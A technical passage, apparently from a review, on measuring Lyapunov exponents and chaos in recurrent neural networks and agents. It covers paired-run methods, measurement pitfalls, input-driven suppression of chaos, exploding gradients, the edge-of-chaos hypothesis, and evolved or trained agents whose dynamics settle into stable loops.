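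Many agents have no usable Jacobian. The environment may be a commercial game or a website whose code the experimenter cannot differentiate, and a robot's speed may jump when its foot hits the ground. If the agent always takes its top-ranked action, the derivative of that action with respect to the hidden state is zero except where the top-ranked action changes, and there it doesn't exist, so a QR calculation would in effect hold the sequence of actions fixed. In these cases, the experimenter can only run displaced copies.

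### Driven networks and short episodes

Vogt and colleagues observed that machine-learning researchers had mostly computed exponents with the input switched off, although people mainly use recurrent networks to process input. To measure a network with input, the experimenter gives the same input sequence to both copies, or calculates the Jacobians along the trajectory it produces. If the statistics of the input do not change over time, almost every sequence gives the same exponents in the long run.

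Estimates made over 100 steps vary between input sequences, so an average over several sequences is safer. Vogt and colleagues used ten sequences of 100 steps. For one task, these were passages from *War and Peace*, and the network had to predict the next character. The estimates had almost stopped changing by the end of each passage. However, the average applies only to inputs like those in the sample. A network that damps differences on Tolstoy's text may amplify them on computer code, and an agent that moves to a new building also receives new kinds of input.

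An agent that runs for 200 steps has only finite-time exponents:

$$\lambda_T(x_0) = \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{d_T}{d_0}$$

Finite-time exponents depend on the starting state $x_0$, the direction of the displacement and the number of steps $T$. For the earlier agent that amplifies differences for 50 steps and then damps them, the exponent is 0.16 after 50 steps and −0.035 after 200. Both values are correct, so a tester needs the one for the length of the actual episode.

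Li and colleagues use a measure of this kind for recurrent agents, averaging the logarithm of the step-to-step change in the gap over 1,000 steps. If the experimenter never shrinks the gap back, the intermediate values cancel and only the first and last gaps affect the average. A gap that starts at 0.0001 and levels off at 1 then gives an exponent of 0.009 whether the growth took 60 steps or 600, so over such a long window the sign of the exponent is more informative than its size.

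The direction of the displacement matters less if the experimenter looks for the one that grows most. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, multiply the Jacobians together and take the largest factor by which the product can stretch any vector. This factor is the most that an infinitely small displacement can grow over the window, and a single random displacement can miss it completely.

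### Actions, tokens and outcomes

Some systems don't allow small displacements. A unit that is either on or off can only change by flipping, and an agent that chooses among four discrete actions, one of which is "left", cannot turn slightly more left.

In networks of on-off units, researchers usually measure the difference between the two copies as the share of units that differ. In a network of 1,000 units, flipping one unit in one copy makes the share 0.1%. If an average of two units differ after one step, the difference has doubled, and the equivalent of the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2 per step. The average must cover many starting states and many choices of flipped unit, because a single trial gives only a whole number of differing units. The initial change can't be smaller than one flipped unit, so only the first few steps show the growth rate. After that the share levels off, at 50% if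 the copies have become unrelated and each unit is on half the time.

For actions and text, a simpler measure is the first step at which two runs produce a different action or token (a word or piece of a word). This measure can also test whether the displacement grows exponentially. By the formula for the prediction horizon, if the exponent is 0.16, a displacement 100 times smaller should delay the first difference by about 29 steps. If reducing the displacement causes no delay, the difference probably comes from somewhere else, such as random draws that the two copies don't share.

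The results must also include pairs of runs that never differ. If 40 out of 100 pairs differ, typically around step 60, and the rest match until the end of the episode, reporting only "step 60" would make the agent look much more sensitive than it is.

The point where two runs first differ also doesn't show whether they later come back together. A robot that goes right and then forward can reach the same spot as one that goes forward and then right. In text, one extra word moves every later word along by one place, so a place-by-place comparison would count almost all of the later words as changed. Edit distance avoids this by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other, so one extra word adds only one to the count.

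An experimenter can also compare only the outcomes of two runs, such as the robot's final position or its return. Young and Pugeault compare total rewards and also calculate an exponent from the sequence of rewards. Outcome distance is closest to what most testers care about, but it can be very coarse. A pass-or-fail test gives a distance of zero between any two successful runs, however different, and the largest possible distance between two nearly identical runs if only one passes.

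### How measurements go wrong

If the experimenter waits too long before shrinking the gap, the gap reaches the size of the attractor and stops growing, which makes the measured exponent too low. At a true exponent of 0.16, a gap of 0.0001 would grow almost nine-million-fold in 100 steps if nothing limited it. If it cannot exceed 1, the measured exponent is 0.09. *Measures of Chaotic Advection in Simulations of Active Nematics* (2026), which tracks pairs of particles in a simulated fluid, obtained consistent estimates with several short intervals but less accurate ones with longer intervals. *Lyapunov exponent of many-particle systems* describes shrinking the gap whenever it has grown ten- or twentyfold, which avoids fixing the interval in advance.

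If the displacement is too small, the experiment measures rounding error instead of sensitivity. *Chaotic Dynamics of Polyatomic Systems with an Emphasis on DNA Models* (2021) gives a rule of thumb for physical simulations that the relative error in the system's energy should be at least ten times smaller than the displacement. Matzner's $10^{-12}$ is well above the rounding errors of double precision, but many neural networks run in single precision, which keeps only about seven digits. Adding $10^{-12}$ to 0.5 then changes nothing, so the experimenter is comparing two identical networks. Young and Pugeault displaced their robots by $10^{-4}$, partly to avoid such errors.

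An estimate can also settle on the wrong value. Dubeibe and Bermúdez-Almanza (2013), in *Optimal conditions for the numerical calculation of the largest Lyapunov exponent*, ran the paired method on four textbook chaotic systems, using several algorithms for advancing the equations in time. With arbitrary choices of displacement and interval, the estimates levelled off, but at different values for different algorithms. They advise looking for settings at which the algorithms agree and, among those, preferring a small displacement and a short interval. Even so, their estimate for one system was 0.13, whereas the derivative-based method gave 0.09.

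It is therefore worth using both methods where a Jacobian exists, as Engelken and colleagues did for random networks. Where none exists, the experimenter can at least test the program on a system with known exponents. *Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software* lists exponents of 0.419 and −1.623 for the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example. Their sum is ln 0.3, as expected, because the map shrinks every area to 30% of its size at each step. According to the page, an older program by Wolf used logarithms to base 2, which make the first exponent 0.605. It is easy to mistake this larger value for a sign of a more chaotic system.

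The distance between two agents depends on how the experimenter combines quantities of different kinds. The state of Young and Pugeault's walking robot includes positions in metres, angles in radians, and speeds. Including the hidden state makes the problem worse. If 512 hidden units each differ by 0.01, together they contribute more to the Euclidean distance than a 20-centimetre difference in the robot's position.

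The choice of units affects an exponent measured over a short run, though not the long-run exponent. If a displacement starts in the hidden state and ends up mostly in the robot's position, switching from metres to millimetres multiplies the final gap by about 1,000. This adds 0.23 per step to an exponent measured over 30 steps, but only 0.007 to one measured over 1,000. Dividing each variable by its usual spread reduces the problem, and Li and colleagues use a normalised distance. Reporting the physical and hidden gaps separately is better still, since it shows which one grew.

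Averages can hide brief moments of extreme sensitivity. If 199 steps each shrink a gap by 5% and one step multiplies it by 1,000, the average exponent is about −0.02, and the agent looks ordered. Storm and colleagues found that sensitivity was similarly concentrated at certain inputs in networks without recurrence. In narrow networks trained to sort points into two classes, large positive exponents formed ridges along the boundary between the classes. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, errors were more common for inputs with larger exponents. The ridges faded in very wide networks. But an agent that chooses between left and right has a similar boundary, so the largest growth in any short window is worth reporting alongside the average.

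If the two runs use different random numbers, noise looks like chaos. In the earlier two-number GRU, each update halves any existing gap in $v$. Suppose two copies start with values of $v$ one millionth apart, but separate sensor noise makes their values of $\tanh(o_t)$ differ by 0.1. After one step the gap in $v$ is 0.05, so it appears to have grown 50,000-fold, although the exponent is −0.69.

A good control is to run a pair with no displacement. If the two runs separate, either their random draws or their rounding must differ. In displaced pairs, giving both runs the same seed may not keep their random draws matched. Once the runs act differently, the simulator may use a different number of draws in each, so that the draw that moves an obstacle in one run sets the sensor noise in the other. Assigning every draw to a particular step and purpose in advance avoids the problem.

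An exponent for the hidden state doesn't show whether the actions change, so the experimenter has to measure the actions directly. If the policy samples its actions, comparing the two copies' action probabilities is more informative than comparing the sampled actions, because a small shift in probability rarely changes which action is drawn.

### What a sound report states

An exponent is hard to interpret without its settings. Readers need to know what the experimenter displaced, by how much, in which norm (the rule for measuring distance), over how many steps and from how many starting points. They also need to know the interval between rescalings, the number of discarded steps, and whether the copies shared their inputs and random draws. The study of simulated fluids reports its displacement, total running time and the rescaling intervals tested, and gives an average over 50 reference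 trajectories with a standard error.

The spread between starting points is as important as the average. Engelken and colleagues distinguish two sources of variation in the estimates, the limited length of each run and real differences between networks. Longer runs reduce only the first, so they cannot remove differences between training seeds.

For the warehouse robot, a report could state that the experimenter displaced the hidden state by 0.0001 in a random direction at 50 starting points. The displaced and undisplaced copies used the same random draws. The experimenter measured the Euclidean distance between them after dividing each variable by its standard deviation in a reference run. Over 200 steps, with the distance rescaled every ten steps, the mean exponent was 0.16 and the standard error was 0.02. Pairs with no displacement stayed identical. The experimenter also ran 50 displaced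 pairs without rescaling, and in 44 of them the robots' actions differed before the episode ended.

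## Recurrent networks before and after training

A network that reads a fixed sequence of data is easier to study than an agent, because two copies of it receive the same input even if their hidden states differ. Such a network can be chaotic before training because of its random weights, and some can remain chaotic afterwards. Whether a network is chaotic also depends on its input, as with one trained network that was chaotic when it received no input but ordered while it read text.

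### Chaos at initialisation

Training starts from random weights, which programmers usually draw using one of a few standard recipes. He initialisation, for example, gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of incoming connections, which keeps signals roughly the same size in narrow and wide networks. Chatziafratis, Sanford and colleagues proved in *On Scrambling Phenomena for Randomly Initialized Recurrent Networks* (2022) that, for a simple recurrent network with such weights, the probability of being chaotic stays above a fixed positive value at all widths beyond some threshold.

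Their network receives no input, and its state is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1. At each step, $x$ passes through a layer of $k$ units, whose weighted outputs add up to the next $x$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i \max(0,\; x-b_i)\right)$$

The weights $a_i$ are random with mean zero and variance $2/k$, the thresholds $b_i$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and "clip" replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1.

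The proof concerns Li–Yorke chaos. Two starting points form a scrambled pair if their trajectories come arbitrarily close to each other again and again but never converge for good. A system is Li–Yorke chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points (too many to put in a list, like the real numbers) in which every pair is scrambled. The definition doesn't involve exponents or require the gap between trajectories to grow exponentially.

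Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that when the state is a single number and the rule is continuous, a loop of exactly three steps guarantees this kind of chaos. For example, one such rule doubles $x$ if $x$ is at most one half and otherwise returns $2(1-x)$. It sends 2/9 to 4/9, then to 8/9, then back to 2/9, so it is chaotic.

Chatziafratis and colleagues find such loops in random networks by treating the graph of the unclipped sum as a kind of random walk. As $x$ increases from 0 to 1, it crosses the units' thresholds one by one, and each newly active unit changes the slope by a random amount. If the sum rises above 1 and then falls below 0 at a larger $x$, a three-step loop must exist. Widening the network adds steps to this walk but makes each one smaller, so the chance of a large enough swing doesn't vanish.

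The result depends on the size of the weights. If their variance is $1/(4k\log k)$ instead of $2/k$, the probability of chaos is at most $1/k$, so wide networks are almost never chaotic. If the variance is $\sigma^2/k$ and $\sigma$ grows with the width, the probability approaches 1. At the standard setting, the probability is small. In a test of several recipes, with 10,000 random networks per recipe and only two units in the first layer, the share of networks with a three-step loop ranged from 2.3% to 13.8%.

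This theorem is weaker than it sounds because the scrambled set can be so small that a randomly chosen starting point almost never belongs to it. The paper states that its theorem rules this out for random networks, but the proof establishes only the three-step loop, which isn't enough. In the paper's model, any $x$ below the smallest threshold goes to exactly zero and stays there, so a network could be Li–Yorke chaotic even though nearly all its runs come to rest.

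The three-step test also fails when the state has more than one number. For large networks, the transition at $g = 1$ is a better guide, and common initialization schemes start networks close to it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that a popular choice is to give the recurrent weights a variance of $1/N$, which in an ungated tanh network is a gain of exactly 1.

Gates also change the starting regime. An LSTM keeps its memory in a vector called the cell state, and at every step the forget gate multiplies each number in it by a factor between 0 and 1. When the gate's bias, a constant that shifts this factor, is high, the factor is close to 1 and the cell mostly copies its old contents, despite the gate's name. Engelken and colleagues calculated the spectra of random LSTMs with 200 units and no input. As they raised the bias, the largest exponent fell and many others gathered near zero, as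 copying would produce. The chaos became weaker, but the estimated dimension of the attractor increased because many directions were nearly neutral. They leave open how far this applies to trained LSTMs that receive input.

### One LSTM, with and without text

In *A Recurrent Neural Network Without Chaos*, Laurent and von Brecht (2016) compared the same trained network with and without its input, after first testing an untrained two-unit LSTM. They drew the untrained network's weights at random and rounded them to whole numbers. They then made 100,000 copies of one starting state, changed each component by at most 0.0000001, and ran the copies for 200 steps without input. The final states covered practically the whole attractor. In a separate pair that started on the attractor, the gap became large after about 50 steps, which suggests that it grew exponentially at a rate of roughly 0.3 per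 step.

They then trained an LSTM with 228 units to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. With all inputs set to zero, two copies that again started within 0.0000001 of each other stayed close for a while and then diverged. Neither settled into a loop during the 1,600 steps shown. With real text as input, two copies that started far apart converged after about 70 steps, so by then the starting state no longer made a difference.

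The evidence is a plot of one hidden unit in one network, and Laurent and von Brecht don't report an exponent for it. But the contrast is large. Someone who tested the network only with its input switched off would have called it chaotic, although it was stable on the task it was trained for. Testing with identical inputs could also make an unstable agent look stable. Both copies of this network read the same words throughout, whereas two copies of an agent whose actions affect its observations can end up receiving different inputs.

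The paper's second contribution is a gated network that cannot be chaotic without input:

$$h_t = \theta_t \odot \tanh(h_{t-1}) + \eta_t \odot \tanh(Wx_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $W$ is a weight matrix, and $\odot$ denotes element-by-element multiplication. The gates $\theta_t$ and $\eta_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the input and the previous hidden state. If the input is zero, the second term is zero. In the first term, tanh never increases a number's magnitude, and the gate then shrinks it by at least some fixed fraction. Every unit therefore decays to zero from any starting state, so zero is the only attractor.

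Laurent and von Brecht compared the two designs by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses among at each step, so lower is better.

| Test | LSTM | Chaos-free network |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, 5 million parameters | 105.1 | 106.3 |
| Text8, 46.4 million parameters | 139.9 | 142.0 |

The chaos-free network is 1 to 2% worse in both tests. For comparison, an earlier study obtained 122.9 on the Penn Treebank with a plain recurrent network of the same size. The ability to produce chaos therefore explains little, if any, of the LSTM's success at predicting words.

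The chaos-free network also had a useful memory. When Laurent and von Brecht fed a two-layer version 1,000 words and then only zeros, the slowest units in the first layer kept some trace of the text for 10 to 20 steps, and the slowest in the second layer kept some for about 100 steps.

The name "chaos-free" is slightly too strong, because the proof rules out chaos only when the network receives no input. With input, the proof limits how large the hidden state can get, but it doesn't show that two copies given the same text converge. The gates depend on the hidden state, so a difference between the copies also changes their gates, which could in principle enlarge the difference.

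### Why input suppresses chaos

The LSTM shows an effect that physicists had described in random networks decades earlier. *Suppressing chaos in neural networks by noise* (Molgedey, Schuchhardt and Schuster, 1992) treated the case of random input. Its formula for the exponent, ln($gs$), suggests that strong input suppresses chaos mainly by pushing units towards the flat ends of the squeezing function, which lowers their typical slope $s$.

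Takasu and Aoyagi (2023), in *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, derive a version that makes the size of the effect easy to calculate. They use a squeezing function similar to tanh. If every unit receives input and the total signal arriving at a unit has a constant variance $V$, the exponent is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{g^2}{\sqrt{1+\pi V}}$$

At a gain of 1.5 without input, $V$ settles at about 0.89 and the exponent is 0.07 per step, so the network is mildly chaotic. The exponent reaches zero when $V$ is 1.29. This requires an input with a typical size of about 0.49, only half the size of the signal that a unit receives from the rest of the network.

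Engelken and colleagues describe a second reason, which matters in networks that change gradually. A small difference grows fastest if the network keeps stretching it in the same direction for a long time. Fluctuating input moves the network to a new state before that can happen, and the new state stretches differences in other directions.

Whether a fluctuating input suppresses a network's chaos depends partly on how fast it fluctuates. In *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009) gave each unit of a chaotic network an oscillating input with its own random timing. At 4 cycles per second, an input of strength 0.04 added an oscillation on top of the chaos, while a strength of 0.2 eliminated the chaos and made every unit repeat a regular cycle in step with the input. A strength of 0.2 suppressed the chaos only between about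 3 and 7 cycles per second. At 20 cycles per second, a strength of 0.44 was needed.

As Rajan and colleagues increased the input, the average response, which is the part of the activity that followed the input, grew smoothly, with no jump at the point where the chaos disappeared. Only the remaining irregular activity showed the change. A researcher who averages over many runs would therefore miss the transition, which is another reason to compare individual runs.

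Input of any strength can fail to suppress the chaos if it reaches too few units, because the rest can stay chaotic among themselves. Takasu and Aoyagi calculate the smallest share of units that must receive input, which rises with the strength of the original chaos. At a gain of 1.5, it is only about 7%. At a gain of 3, very strong input to 60% of the units eventually suppressed the chaos, while the same input to 40% did not.

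It also matters whether all the units receive the same signal. In *balanced networks*, strong inhibition cancels most of the incoming excitation and much of any shared input. *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks* (2022) found that input had to be much stronger to suppress chaos in these networks when it was shared than when it differed between units, and that learning succeeded only if the chaos was suppressed.

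Input can instead destabilize a gated network. In the model of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, a constant input can push a stable network abruptly into strong chaos. This happens through a gate that controls how strongly each unit's output reaches the others, so an input that opens the gate raises the effective gain. LSTMs and GRUs have related gates, so a trained agent may not become steadier when it receives more input.

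### Training one path and leaving the others

Training can also remove chaos by changing the weights, but the change may be local. In *Complexity without chaos*, Laje and Buonomano (2012) trained ten random networks of 800 units with a gain of 1.8, well inside the chaotic regime. They used a brief input pulse to start each network from roughly the same state and recorded its activity over the next two seconds. They then adjusted the recurrent weights so that every unit would reproduce its own recorded activity, even from slightly different starting states.

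They measured the largest exponent before and after training, for the trained pulse and for a second pulse not used in training. The last column shows how much a small difference would grow over two seconds, calculated from each exponent.

| Path | Exponent per second | Growth in two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained pulse, before | 7.12 | about 1.5 million times |
| Trained pulse, after | 0.05 | about 1.1 times |
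| Second pulse, before | 7.29 | about 2.1 million times |
| Second pulse, after | 3.05 | about 450 times |

Training almost eliminated the divergence along the taught path. The remaining divergence of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.45, is indistinguishable from zero, although one of the ten networks still diverged. Differences after the second pulse grew more slowly than before but still exponentially. Several seconds after the trained period ended, eight of the ten networks were chaotic and the other two had entered limit cycles.

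The trained path remained stable under continuous noise in all 800 units, and the networks could time a response over delays about five times longer than networks trained with two alternative methods could. But this stability depended on the pulse and lasted only for the trained period. A tester who used only the trained pulse and stopped after two seconds would have thought the network was ordered, while one who used the other pulse would have thought the same network, with the same weights, was chaotic.

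The stability of a learned path also depends on the training method. Engelken and colleagues used three algorithms to train networks of 500 units to produce the same output, an oscillation with a changing frequency. The algorithms were ordinary gradient training, full-FORCE, and a method related to full-FORCE that makes a simpler change to the weights. Full-FORCE adjusts all the recurrent weights so that each unit matches its counterpart in a second network that already performs the task. It gave a more negative largest exponent than the other two, which means that networks trained with it recover more quickly from a small disturbance.

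In networks that read data, much of the change happens early in training. Vogt and colleagues tracked the spectra of LSTMs trained on *War and Peace*, starting from weights of very different sizes. The spectra changed rapidly during the first few passes through the training text and then barely moved, although the networks took about 26 passes on average to reach their lowest error on held-out text. The mean exponent rose toward its final value, so volumes in the hidden state shrank more slowly as the networks learned.

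### Exploding and vanishing gradients

The usual way to train a recurrent network is to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error and adjust it accordingly. These contributions form the gradient. An error at step $t$ may result from something the network stored at an earlier step $r$, so the calculation needs to know how strongly the earlier hidden state affected the later one. The answer is a product of Jacobians:

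$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_r} = J_t\,J_{t-1}\cdots J_{r+1}$$

The same product determines both how fast two copies separate in the forward direction and how large the training signal is in the backward direction. At an exponent of 0.16, the product grows almost nine-million-fold over 100 steps, so tiny details of the distant past dominate the gradient. At −0.16, it shrinks by the same factor, and the network receives almost no information about what it should have retained.

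In *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz turned this observation into theorems. If a network converges to a stable resting state or a repeating loop, the product of Jacobians vanishes exponentially and the gradient stays bounded. If it converges to a chaotic attractor, the gradient grows without limit for almost every starting state. The results hold with or without external input, and for LSTMs and GRUs as well as plain networks. Gates can slow the loss of a training signal, but they can't prevent the gradient from exploding once the network is chaotic.

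These statements are about infinitely long sequences. Over 100 steps at an exponent of 0.01, the product grows only 2.7-fold, which need not disturb training. Programmers can also train chaotic networks deliberately, and sometimes must, because a faithful model of a chaotic system such as the weather must itself be chaotic. Mikhaeil and colleagues do this by occasionally replacing the network's state during training with one taken from the data, which breaks the long product into shorter ones. They space the replacements according to the system's exponents. At an exponent of 0.16, replacing the state every 14 steps would limit the growth to about tenfold.

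If the task doesn't call for chaos, gradient training therefore works best on networks whose largest exponents are near zero along the training sequences. Engelken and colleagues recommend choosing initial weights accordingly, and predict that networks that have learned long-range dependencies will have some exponents near zero. The pressure toward near-zero exponents applies only to training sequences, not to unfamiliar input or the absence of input. This may be why the LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank could be stable on text and chaotic without input. Evolution doesn't calculate gradients through time, so evolved agents aren't subject to this pressure.

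### Do networks compute best at the edge of chaos?

The idea that they do is older than most of these measurements. A strongly ordered network quickly forgets its input. In a chaotic network, irrelevant differences from the past grow until they obscure the input. A network between the two should be able to keep information for a long time without amplifying errors.

The best-known support for the idea comes from Bertschinger and Natschläger's *Real-Time Computation at the Edge of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2004). They studied randomly connected on-off units that received a changing input, and calculated where the boundary between order and chaos lies. Only networks near this boundary could perform complex computations on the input sequence. In a companion paper, *At the Edge of Chaos*, Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein proposed a measure of a network's computational complexity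 and found that it peaked near the same boundary.

Takasu and Aoyagi found a similar peak in a memory test. They left the recurrent weights random and trained only a simple readout, an approach called reservoir computing. The readout had to reproduce the input from one step ago, two steps ago and so on, and they added up its scores over all delays. When 15% or 50% of the units received input, stronger input moved the network from chaos to order, and the total score was highest where the exponent was close to zero. When only 5% or 7% of the units received input, the network stayed chaotic and its memory stayed poor.

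This is good evidence for one kind of network and one kind of task. A near-zero exponent should help a network remember old input, but other tasks can have a different optimum. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a review of the field, describes Carroll's work, in which reservoirs performed best away from the edge of stability. Their entropy, a measure of how varied their activity is, was highest near the edge, but their predictions weren't necessarily most accurate there. *Organized chaos in the head*, a summary from the German research alliance JARA, reports that a team led by Moritz Helias found chaotic networks better suited to classifying certain patterns. Chaos may help with this because it makes the network's responses to similar inputs more different.

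The spectral radius of a recurrent network is the size of its weight matrix's largest eigenvalue. A value of about 1 marks the edge of chaos only when the network is silent and receives no input. In the example calculated above, a large network with a spectral radius of 1.5 reaches the edge only when it receives moderately strong input, and stronger input makes it ordered. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) still describes recurrent networks as computing optimally at the edge of chaos, and places that edge at a spectral radius of about 1.

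Evidence from trained networks is less favourable to the hypothesis. Laurent and von Brecht's chaos-free network nearly matched the LSTM, although it has no chaotic regime without input. Its memory came from units that decay slowly. Gated networks don't have to be exactly at the edge of chaos either, since their gates can preserve memory over a wide range of settings. The benefit may come simply from slow forgetting, which is common near the edge of chaos but also occurs elsewhere.

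A good starting point for training may also differ from a good end point. Laje and Buonomano started with strongly chaotic networks because these produce rich activity, and then made the useful part of that activity stable. Their result supports starting in the chaotic regime but not staying there. Recent work on random networks is also relevant mainly to the starting point. Xie and colleagues measured exponents in untrained networks with a few very strong connections. These networks stayed near the edge of chaos over a wider range of gains than ordinary random networks did, so a programmer could tune them less precisely, but their activity occupied fewer dimensions.

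A direct test would train many networks on one task, measure their exponents on the data they process, and check whether the best performers have exponents near zero. Vogt and colleagues came close when they trained LSTMs on *War and Peace* with 60 combinations of two training settings and compared each network's spectrum with its error. They concluded that the spectrum could help identify promising settings early in training. That is weaker than the claim that networks perform best with an exponent of zero, and a tester can't infer from it that a network with a good score has an exponent near zero.

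## Trained agents whose behaviour settles

A network that is stable on fixed input, like the LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, may still be unstable in a closed loop. Several researchers have nevertheless found trained or evolved recurrent networks on the ordered side of the boundary, including some that control agents. They measured order in different ways, not all of which compare two runs.

### Foragers that evolve towards order

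Khajehabdollahi and colleagues evolved agents that search for food on a simulated flat field. Fifty agents share the field with 100 pieces of food, and new food replaces whatever they eat. Each agent has a network of 12 neurons. Four sense the direction and distance of the nearest food and the agent's own speed and energy, four are hidden, and four control acceleration and turning. Agents use energy to move and gain it by eating. After 2,000 steps, a genetic algorithm copies, mutates and mates the agents with the highest average energy to produce the next generation.

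The hidden and motor neurons are always either +1 or −1. At every step, the program goes through them ten times in random order and flips each one with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\,\Delta E}}$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the change in the network's energy that the flip would cause. This energy is low when the neurons' values fit the connections between them, and it has nothing to do with food. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how random the network is. A flip that raises the energy by 2 has a probability of 45% at $\beta = 0.1$, 12% at $\beta = 1$ and about two in a billion at $\beta = 10$. Networks that start at these values are supercritical, critical and subcritical, respectively. Evolution can change $\beta$ as well as the connections.

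In this model, the critical point is where the heat capacity peaks. The heat capacity is $\beta^2$ times the variance of the network's energy. It is small in a cold network, which stays in one low-energy pattern, and also in a very hot one, where $\beta^2$ is tiny. The distance from criticality, $\delta$, is the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which $\beta$ must be multiplied to reach the peak. A negative $\delta$ means that the network is colder than its critical point.

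Khajehabdollahi and colleagues started 32 populations at values of $\delta$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and evolved them for 4,000 generations. Almost all the populations that learned to forage ended up subcritical ("all" in the abstract). Those that started near the critical point or moderately above it ended at about −0.41, so their networks would have to be 2.6 times as hot to be critical. Populations that started far below the critical point stayed there and often foraged less well.

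In a harder version of the task, agents had to slow down almost to a stop before they could eat. Most populations that started subcritical failed completely and never moved, which preserved their initial energy. Populations that started critical solved the task and again became subcritical, but they stayed closer to the critical point than on the easy task. The difference was statistically clear, and it appeared again when the researchers replaced the genetic algorithm with an evolution strategy, which shifts the average of a population's weights towards the better performers.

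Some of the movement toward order may be drift rather than selection by the foraging task. With the evolution strategy, populations tended to become subcritical even without selection pressure. In the genetic algorithm, the initial weights lie between −1 and 1, while mutation draws new ones between −2 and 2. Doubling every weight has the same effect on the flips as doubling $\beta$, and would change $\delta$ by −0.30. Mating averages the parents' weights, which counteracts this, so the size of the effect is unclear. The difference between the easy and hard tasks is better evidence of selection, because the same mutations occur in both.

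None of this shows that the agents have a negative Lyapunov exponent. Their networks are random by design, and the researchers obtain the heat capacity from a single network with its sensors held at recorded values, which leaves out the closed loop. A cold network can also get stuck in one of several low-energy patterns for a long time, and two copies stuck in different patterns stay different.

### Equal scores and different robustness

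Khajehabdollahi and colleagues also tested how well the evolved agents coped with changes. They first extended the agents' lives from 2,000 steps to 50,000, using 54 populations with a critical start and 54 with a subcritical one. Of the populations with a critical start, 53 kept gaining energy at almost the same rate as before. Of those with a subcritical start, 28 did so too, 19 lost their energy soon after step 2,000, and the other seven fit neither group.

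The 19 populations that failed had scored as well at 2,000 steps as the 28 that succeeded. Their agents had evolved to keep accelerating throughout their lives. By step 2,000 they were moving so fast that feeding could no longer supply the energy they used to move, but the test ended before this affected their score. The successful agents sped up and slowed down repeatedly. A longer run or a check of the agents' speed would have revealed the problem, but more 2,000-step runs would probably have given similarly good scores.

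The researchers then perturbed the genome by shifting every connection weight up or down by the same amount $f$. Fitness fell roughly as $e^{-2.26f}$ in populations with a critical start and as $e^{-5.03f}$ in those with a subcritical start. At $f = 0.2$, the agents would keep about 64% and 37% of their fitness. So the agents with the less random networks were more sensitive to changes in their weights. An agent that is stable against one kind of perturbation may not be stable against another, so a tester who plans to store an agent's weights with fewer digits should test that change directly.

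It is better to start evolution near the critical point, even if the best agents turn out to be subcritical. Populations in these experiments moved towards order but not back, so a population that starts too far into the ordered regime may never reach a good solution.

### Evolved networks with a measured exponent

Matzner measured Lyapunov exponents in evolved networks of 151 neurons, using the paired-run procedure described earlier. The networks received a sequence of random numbers, and their fitness depended on how well they reproduced earlier inputs and calculated a formula involving the previous 30 inputs. In five runs of 2,000 generations each, the great majority of the networks had exponents between −0.3 and 0, and very few were chaotic.

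The best evolved network was further from the edge of chaos than the best random one. The evolved network's exponent was −0.265, so a small difference halves in under three steps. The best of the random networks, in which Matzner trained only the readout, had an exponent of −0.028, so a small difference takes about 25 steps to halve. But the evolved network had a much lower error on the memory task, 0.009 compared with 0.263. The two did about equally well on the formula.

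The evolved network's wiring suggests how it could remember old inputs even though differences fade so quickly in it. It had only 383 connections, all between nearby neurons, and just one led out of the input neuron. A chain of neurons that each pass their value to the next can hold an input for many steps and then lose it completely at the end. If the evolved network worked in a similar way, it could have both a good memory and a clearly negative exponent. Matzner's random networks performed best near the edge of chaos, as in earlier studies, but the evolved network performed better than they did and was not near that edge.

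These networks did not act, so their outputs had no effect on their inputs.

### Policies that settle into loops

The most direct evidence about acting agents comes from Li and colleagues, who measured the closed loop. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs, and Mamba networks (a newer recurrent design) on random 10 × 10 mazes, where the agent sees only the nine cells around it, and on Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. They used either an evolution strategy or PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts the weights by gradients.

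The agent attempts the same maze or level several times in a row. When it reaches the goal, the program returns it to the start but leaves its hidden state unchanged. The joint state of agent and environment therefore evolves by two rules:

$$(s_{t+1}, h_{t+1}) = \begin{cases} \text{ordinary step} & \text{if the goal is not yet reached}\\ \text{return } s \text{ to the start, keep } h & \text{if it is}\end{cases}$$

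Training rewards the agent for doing well over the whole series of attempts. In the mazes, only the length of the last path counts, so an agent can explore at first and still do well if it remembers what it finds.

After a few attempts at a new maze or level, the agents settled into a fixed route. The reset forces the agent's position to repeat. The hidden state is never reset, yet it also traced a closed loop, typically returning to within about 0.00001 of its earlier value after one full circuit. Li and colleagues show such loops in eight Procgen games, for all three kinds of network and both training methods.

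The 1,000-step paired-run measure was applied to the joint state to test whether the loops were stable. The average growth rate was mostly negative in GRU agents evolved on mazes, and in GRU and Mamba agents trained with PPO on the Procgen game Jumper. The same procedure gave positive values for untrained networks with random weights.

Li and colleagues plot these values, and an earlier maze study with the same first author, *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025), gives some numbers. Its evolved GRU agent reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes. With a displacement of 0.01, the most common exponent was about −0.004 for the trained network and 0.028 for a random one. The trained network's exponent also stayed negative for larger displacements than the random network's did.

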